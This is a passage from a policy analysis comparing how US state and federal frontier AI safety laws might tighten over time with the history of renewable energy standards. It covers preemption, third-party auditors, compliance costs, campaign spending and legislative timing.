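Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Her objection also applies to the July bill, though to fewer laws. Most of the arguments about competence would support a federal floor just as well, since Congress could license auditors and set minimum standards while leaving California free to add to them. Only the argument about uniformity requires a ceiling, so the choice depends largely on how burdensome differing state rules are likely to be.

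Timing is a more practical objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the bar on state laws would take effect at once, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it became law on January 1, 2027, those rules would be due at the end of June, and auditors could apply for licences only after that. A group that favours the bill, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*).

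A ceiling would also reduce the number of people who could tighten the rules later. The under secretary could make the framework requirements stricter but could only raise the computing and spending thresholds, and raising them would mean the rules covered fewer companies. Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make AI safety a priority. If federal officials neglected the rules, states could enforce the existing duties but could not add new ones in the same areas.

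Lawmakers have so far tried out frontier AI rules in the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international approaches, calls states "laboratories of democracy". The FRONTIER Act supports that description, since its disclosure and audit duties closely resemble ones that states wrote first. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had far fewer state rules to draw on.

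How broadly a federal law limits state laws can matter as much as whether it limits them at all. Bullock judged the June draft harmful overall because its bar on state laws was so broad, but said replacing state laws one for one with federal equivalents would be a reasonable compromise. After the sponsors narrowed the bar, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he said it still had flaws.

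### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. In *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, Giella (2026) reports that Senator Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, promised to advance mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and to make developers liable for the risks they create. Senator John Hickenlooper had asked both men for a plan on AI. In his letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he calls for outside evaluation and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, but takes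 no position on state laws.

Hickenlooper estimated that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump, who has wanted to limit state AI laws since at least 2025, can also veto any bill that passes. A federal safety law would therefore need some Republican support, and limits on state law are an obvious request in return. Trahan accepted that exchange in June. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

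## Which causes of rising renewable targets are present for frontier AI laws

Even if Congress leaves states free to tighten their frontier AI laws, they still need a reason to do it. Some causes of rising renewable targets depend on features of the electricity business that AI lacks. The table lists the main causes, with an assessment of whether each is present for AI.

| Cause | Renewable standards | Frontier AI laws |
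|---|---|---|
| Party control | Democratic control went with higher targets | Present |
| A number to raise | The percentage of sales | Partly present |
| Companies that gain from stricter rules | Wind and solar developers, some utilities | Partly present |
| A way to recover the cost | Regulated utilities charge customers | Absent, though audits look cheap |
| Companies that can't easily leave | Utilities serve a fixed territory | Partly present |
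| Compliance that officials can count | Certificates | Absent |
| Divided opposition | In some states | Present for now |
| Time for support to build | About two decades | Absent |

### Party control and rivalry

Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois, much as they did in most states that passed 100 percent laws. The parties may also be less divided on AI than on energy. The California Senate gave final approval to SB 813, the law on independent assessors, by 37 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But SB 813 puts no new duty on developers, so the vote is weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on a stricter bill.

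Rivalry between states was a weak explanation for rising renewable targets, and there is only a little more evidence of it for frontier AI laws. The best example is a statement by Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, reprinted in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), that California had the country's first frontier AI law but "does not yet have the strongest". He promised to start changing that in January, but he named no other state, and the changes he wants come from a report that Newsom ordered after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois, which is imitation rather than rivalry.

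### A number to raise

A legislature can raise a renewable target from 33 to 50 percent by changing one figure. Frontier AI duties differ in kind, so a legislature that wants to move from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to requiring them to pass an outside test has to design a new duty and decide who will carry it out.

The AI laws do contain some numbers that legislators could tighten.

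| Number | Current value | A stricter value | What the change would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 24 hours | Earlier warning, with less complete information |
| Audit frequency | Yearly in Illinois | Every quarter | Earlier discovery of broken promises |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | More models, many of them low-risk |
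| Revenue threshold | $500 million in California and New York | $100 million | Companies that build powerful models but sell little |

Cutting California's reporting time to 72 hours would give officials 12 more days to act, which could matter a great deal if an attack were still spreading. But legislators can shorten the deadline only so far, and a shorter deadline does nothing for incidents outside the law's definition. Auditing a company four times a year would similarly add little if its framework makes only weak promises, because the audits would only check whether the company kept them.

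Coverage thresholds look more useful. A company could raise $5 billion, train a model above the computing threshold and use it only for its own research. It would have little revenue, so it would escape most of the duties in California and New York. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, wants the rules to cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever their revenue.

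As developers train larger models, more models cross the computing threshold without any change in the law. But better training methods can bring equally capable models below it. If a new method halves the computing needed, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations takes 0.75 × 10^26. CSIS notes in its comparison of state and international rules that the European Union sets lower thresholds and lets officials designate smaller models that pose serious risks.

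The limit in Senator Becker's bill on the share of computing that developers may use for self-improvement is the closest thing to a renewable percentage. Officials could lower it from, say, 20 percent to 10, but they would first have to decide what counts as self-improvement. If an engineer uses an AI model to fix a bug in the code that trains the next model, a company will want to call that ordinary engineering. There are far fewer disputes of this kind over whether a megawatt-hour of wind power counts as renewable.

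### Companies that would gain

By 2011, more than 20 renewable companies and trade groups supported California's 33 percent bill. In a Legal Planet article on sequencing, law professor Eric Biber recommends creating such supporters by subsidizing specific industries, because spreading the money thinly won't produce investments large enough to change anyone's politics.

California's SB 53 required documents from developers but did not create sales for any other company. Illinois came closer to the renewable mandates in July 2026, when its yearly audit requirement gave auditors customers who have to buy.

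So far non-profits have done most of the pushing for frontier AI laws that wind and solar companies did for renewable targets. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks of AI, was the source of SB 813, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill lets California approve assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's Andrew Freedman said it would press states and the federal government to "mandate that IVOs measure and address risk". Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill's other supporters as AI safety advocacy groups. These groups resemble the Blue Planet Foundation, which campaigned for Hawaii's target, more than Vestas, which built a factory in Colorado.

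#### How large the audit business could become

AI audit companies would probably have far less money at stake than wind and solar developers had. Nobody has a good count of AI auditors, and California's registry won't provide one until it opens in 2029, but a rough comparison is possible. If ten AI developers each paid $10 million a year for audits, the business would be worth $100 million a year. California's utility regulator estimated in 2009 that a 33 percent renewable standard would require $115 billion of infrastructure by 2020, or roughly $10 billion a year, which is a hundred times as much. Even if audits cost ten times what this calculation assumes, the renewable figure would still be about ten times larger.

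The business could gain political weight if large accounting firms entered it. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have put the president of the state accountancy board on a commission to write AI standards. Legislators dropped the commission, but the law still requires officials to follow existing professional audit standards where practicable, which would suit firms that already use them.

Insurers are another possible ally, though there is little sign they have lobbied for these laws. If courts made developers pay for harm their models cause, developers would want insurance, and insurers would want a reliable audit before setting a price. SB 813 helps slightly by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

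#### The risk of capture

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have helped developers much more than the final law does. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by models that an approved private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By May, legislators had reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). The final law includes neither the immunity nor the presumption.

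The immunity would have given developers a strong reason to find a lenient certifier. If one body issued certificates after six months of testing and another after two weeks, and both certificates gave the same protection in court, most companies would choose the second. The immunity would also have left less liability for insurers to cover.

The law still lets the company under assessment pay its assessor. The fee must be at market rates and may not depend on the result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire a different assessor the next year. An assessor with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and would have little chance of replacing it because there are few possible customers. Under a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer, but that alone would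 not determine who pays them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who analysed the federal bills, noted that California's November recommendations let the legislature decide who selects and pays evaluators.

Expertise is also scarce. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another at Anthropic, and an adviser on the paper at OpenAI. Regulators and developers are hiring from the same small group, and auditors will have to draw on it too, though these moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased.

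The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a software industry group that opposes the law, has made a related argument. It warned that state approval would itself give an assessor credibility with customers and courts, so California should not grant it without rigorous and consistent criteria. The warning is reasonable, because a weak audit with the state's name on it could reassure people more than no audit would, and protect the audited company from calls for stricter rules.

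Auditors could become a significant constituency if more states require their services. For now they are few, and most of the laws that would bring them the income they hope for haven't passed.

### Cost and who pays it

Xcel could build wind farms, charge its customers for them and earn a regulated return. No regulator guarantees AI developers anything similar. AI developers are more like the Texas retailers, which had to buy certificates while competing for customers, and which asked for smaller requirements.

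How much this matters depends on whether rivals bear the same cost. If a law covers all the leading developers, they can all raise prices or accept slightly lower profits, and none loses much business to the others. A competitor the law doesn't cover, such as a smaller company below the revenue threshold, is a bigger threat.

Reliable estimates of compliance costs are hard to find. The Senate Committee on Appropriations called even California's own cost of approving certifiers under the 2025 version of SB 813 "unknown, potentially significant". Companies' costs would depend on how much access auditors get and how often a company releases a model.

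For illustration, an audit team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.1 percent for one with $10 billion. But if a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, a two-month wait for test results would cost up to $400 million, or 40 times the annual cost of the audit team.

These figures are invented, but the difference in scale may partly explain why companies have accepted duties to publish, report and undergo audits more readily than a ban on releasing a model. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which contained such a ban, and supported SB 813, which could not delay a release.

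Anthropic doesn't fit that explanation as well. In 2024 it said that outside testing should become a central part of AI regulation, but that industry, government and academics needed to work out the details by trial. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, he compared powerful models to aircraft and said the government should block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards.

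Anthropic may also have a commercial motive, since a developer that already pays for careful testing gains if its rivals have to do the same. But Amodei's proposal could stop Anthropic's own releases too, so self-interest explains Anthropic's position less fully than it explained Xcel's.

AI laws have one political advantage over renewable standards, which lose support when people expect higher bills. An AI audit doesn't add a charge to household bills, so voters are unlikely to notice its cost. A legislature can therefore require audits without the worry about bills that led Hochul to retreat in New York.

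### Whether companies can leave

Unlike a utility, which can't move its customers or power lines to another state, an AI developer can move its offices, and California has the most to lose. Governor Newsom's September order says 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, and presents this as proof that regulation and growth are compatible (State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)). Their presence shows at most that a mild law did not drive them out, because they were there long before the rules and SB 53 has applied for less than a year.

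Moving its headquarters may do little to help a developer avoid state AI laws. New York and Illinois have both written duties for developers whose headquarters are mostly in California. A company that moved to Texas but kept selling to New Yorkers would still be subject to New York's law.

A developer could escape a rule on sales only by withholding its model from the state. California has about 12 percent of the US population, so a developer with $5 billion in US revenue, spread evenly by population, would give up about $600 million a year to avoid a $10 million audit. It might still withhold one product if the state demanded expensive changes, but leaving the whole market would rarely be worth the lost revenue.

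Rules on training are easier to avoid, because a developer can train a model in another state or country without its customers noticing. California's newest proposals move toward such rules, since they would limit computing for self-improvement or let officials halt training. The state could try to reach work done elsewhere by making compliance a condition of selling the finished model in California, but that would revive the constitutional argument over how far a state may burden business outside its borders. It also would not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use.

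Exit is therefore a weak threat against rules on products that residents use, and a stronger one against the rules that worry developers most.

### Checking compliance

A supplier that owes 300,000 renewable certificates either retires 300,000 or pays for the shortfall. Officials may argue over which plants qualify, but after that they only have to count the certificates. SB 53 requires a developer to follow a safety framework that it wrote itself, and deciding whether the developer followed it can take a lot of judgement.

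Companies have a reason to write vague frameworks, because specific promises are easier to break. Suppose company A promises to "test for cyberattack abilities before release", and company B promises to withhold any model that completes more than five of 20 simulated attacks. Company A runs a brief test and releases its model. Company B runs all 20 attacks, finds that its model completes six, adds safeguards and releases it. Company B has broken its promise and A has not, even though B's model may be safer.

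*Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the main choices California has to make, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by importance. More detail would make compliance easier to judge, but it could also lock in a test that becomes useless when the next models are released.

SB 813 nearly gave officials a minimum standard they could raise over time. Its June version would have had the commission publish a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it, and review both at least once a year. The enacted law instead sets criteria for the assessors. It defines an audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and those controls can work perfectly even if the law requires little.

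This affects decisions to tighten the law as well as enforcement. In Colorado, it was clear that Xcel would reach 10 percent nearly eight years early, so raising the target looked safe. Legislators have no comparable sign that AI companies can easily meet a stricter duty, but they do hear about failures. They can conclude from a break-in that the current rules are too weak, but they can't learn from it what level of safety companies could achieve or at what cost.

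California's November recommendations call for state-set standards, which would help with part of this. Even with those standards, an evaluator may find no dangerous ability in a model only because the test was poor.

### Campaign money

The AI industry has spent heavily on elections, but it is divided over regulation. The committee Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state law. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

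Most of the contest was in one race, the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was not a simple victory for industry money and would not necessarily scare other candidates away from the subject.

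Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had warned the spending would deter state legislators. Little evidence supports that so far. California has moved toward stricter rules since the primary, and Bores's opponent won without rejecting AI safety. A less prominent legislator might still be deterred, and there would be no record of the bills they chose not to introduce.

By late June, groups favouring lighter AI rules had spent $22 million and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). Advocates of renewable power rarely matched their opponents' spending. For example, opponents of Colorado's 2004 ballot measure raised three times as much as its supporters.

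The committees then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He attributes this to public anger about data centres and jobs. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In one of the exceptions, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either AI network also lost. But Democrats generally did well that year, so the defeats don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

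White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for crypto and AI money in the first 12 competitive races with a result. That count is less useful for AI than it sounds, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million the committees spent on the losing side of those races was crypto money in a single Ohio contest. One of the few wins, in Colorado, went to a candidate with support from the AI safety side.

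Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November, Stan reported. They may have been concerned about electricity, water or noise, so their votes do not necessarily mean that they want audits of frontier models. Still, a legislator who proposes such audits has less reason to fear voters than one who proposed a costly renewable target.

Supporters of stricter AI laws depend a good deal on one developer, Anthropic. Sledge reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. If Anthropic changed its mind, these supporters could lose a large donor and their best example of a developer willing to accept binding rules. Support for renewable targets, by contrast, was spread across many firms, and California's 33 percent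 law passed even though PG&E wanted changes.

### Twenty years or two

California passed six renewable and clean electricity laws in 20 years, about one every four years. The time between laws was often useful because solar panels became cheaper, companies built plants, and legislators could see whether suppliers had met the last target. Even between laws, most standards rose every year on a fixed schedule.

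The AI laws have no such schedule, and they become less effective if legislators are slow to update them. A 20 percent renewable requirement still delivers 20 percent if legislators leave it unchanged for five years, but a safety test written for today's models may miss what models can do in two years. *Trust but Verify* makes this point with SB 53's first year, during which risks that had been hypothetical when the law passed became documented incidents.

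New California laws usually take effect the following January, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). A bill introduced in December 2026 and signed in September 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The legislature can act faster with an urgency clause, but that requires a two-thirds vote. Executive orders and emergency powers are faster still but less secure than a statute.

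Even the laws already enacted are being implemented slowly. SB 813 gives officials until January 2028 to set criteria for assessors. Moses gives a date of May 2027, probably because Newsom told agencies to speed up, but assessors must then apply and get approval. Most of the new wind capacity that renewable standards produced came at least five years after the standards took effect. If an audit industry takes as long to become politically useful, it would not help until the 2030s.

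One remedy would be to let an agency update the standards without a new law each time, as the June version of SB 813 would have done. That would be closer to the yearly increases in a renewable standard, though an agency could also choose to do nothing.

### The case that modest laws lead to stricter ones

*Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and argues that states will need stronger evaluation, better incident reporting and a response to self-improving AI. California already has legal definitions of a frontier developer and a critical safety incident, an office that receives reports, and companies with staff who write safety frameworks. Its legislature can therefore add an audit requirement by amending a modest existing law instead of starting again.

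Becerra has adopted this view most openly, calling Newsom's recommendations a starting point he will build on. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, supports adding evaluators inside companies, minimum safety standards and powers to order corrections. He also wants to fix the thresholds so that existing laws cover the riskiest activity. These are changes to the structure SB 53 created.

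The sequence of events helps their argument, because it is what we would expect if each step made the next one easier. Within 14 months of signing SB 53, Newsom had signed two laws on auditors and published recommendations for mandatory standards. Illinois started from a similar framework and added the yearly audit that California had dropped. Anthropic moved from favouring experiments with outside testing to demanding that such testing be compulsory.

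It is harder to show that SB 53 caused any of it. In 2024, before there was a modest law to build on, California's legislature passed Wiener's bill with audits and a shutdown requirement, and it failed only because of a veto. The break-in and the alarm that followed could have revived those ideas without SB 53. The theory of sequencing also relies on early policy creating companies that push for more of it, and auditors have had almost no time to grow.

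SB 53's designers made the more convincing part of the case when they argued that companies' disclosures help lawmakers write better rules later. The disclosures could improve the next law even if they did little to win votes for it.

### The case that they become a ceiling

Few people have argued the opposite in full, but several have supplied parts of the argument. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law. New York's original bill and one version of SB 53 required outside evaluation, but the final laws require companies only to disclose whether they use it. CSIS regards this convergence as a possible model for a federal law. A critic could conclude from the same record that companies in effect decide how strict the law may be.

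Once a mild rule exists, it can become the benchmark. Hochul used California's law to weaken New York's, and companies could then ask Congress for the same terms nationwide. Sacha Haworth has complained that Congress would do this, turning a state floor into a federal ceiling. Politicians may also feel less pressure to act when they can already call their state's law "nation-leading".

Raemon, a commenter on Moses's article, raises a different objection, that the next few models will probably be safe enough to pass safety requirements and the real danger is how fast companies are moving toward much more powerful ones. On this view, stricter tests would be "more like a speedbump than a real delay". A state could keep tightening its rules, adding an audit, then a second audit, then an evaluator inside the company, without ever slowing development.

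Raemon's argument depends on a forecast about the next models, and other safety advocates would dispute that forecast. The argument also applies less to California's current bills, which include limits on self-improvement as well as tests. But Raemon identifies a way a law could get steadily stricter without reducing the risk its supporters worry about most.

Recent events have weakened the claim that mild laws set a lasting limit within the states. CSIS's analysis, which covered events through June 2026, reported that the idea of a shutdown power had lost support. Five months later, California's own agencies recommended one. By then, Illinois had enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had rejected. The claim is stronger for Congress, which could stop states from making such changes. When Newsom released California's recommendations, he asked Congress to adopt the state's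 framework or use it as a floor and not a ceiling, Newsroom America reported.
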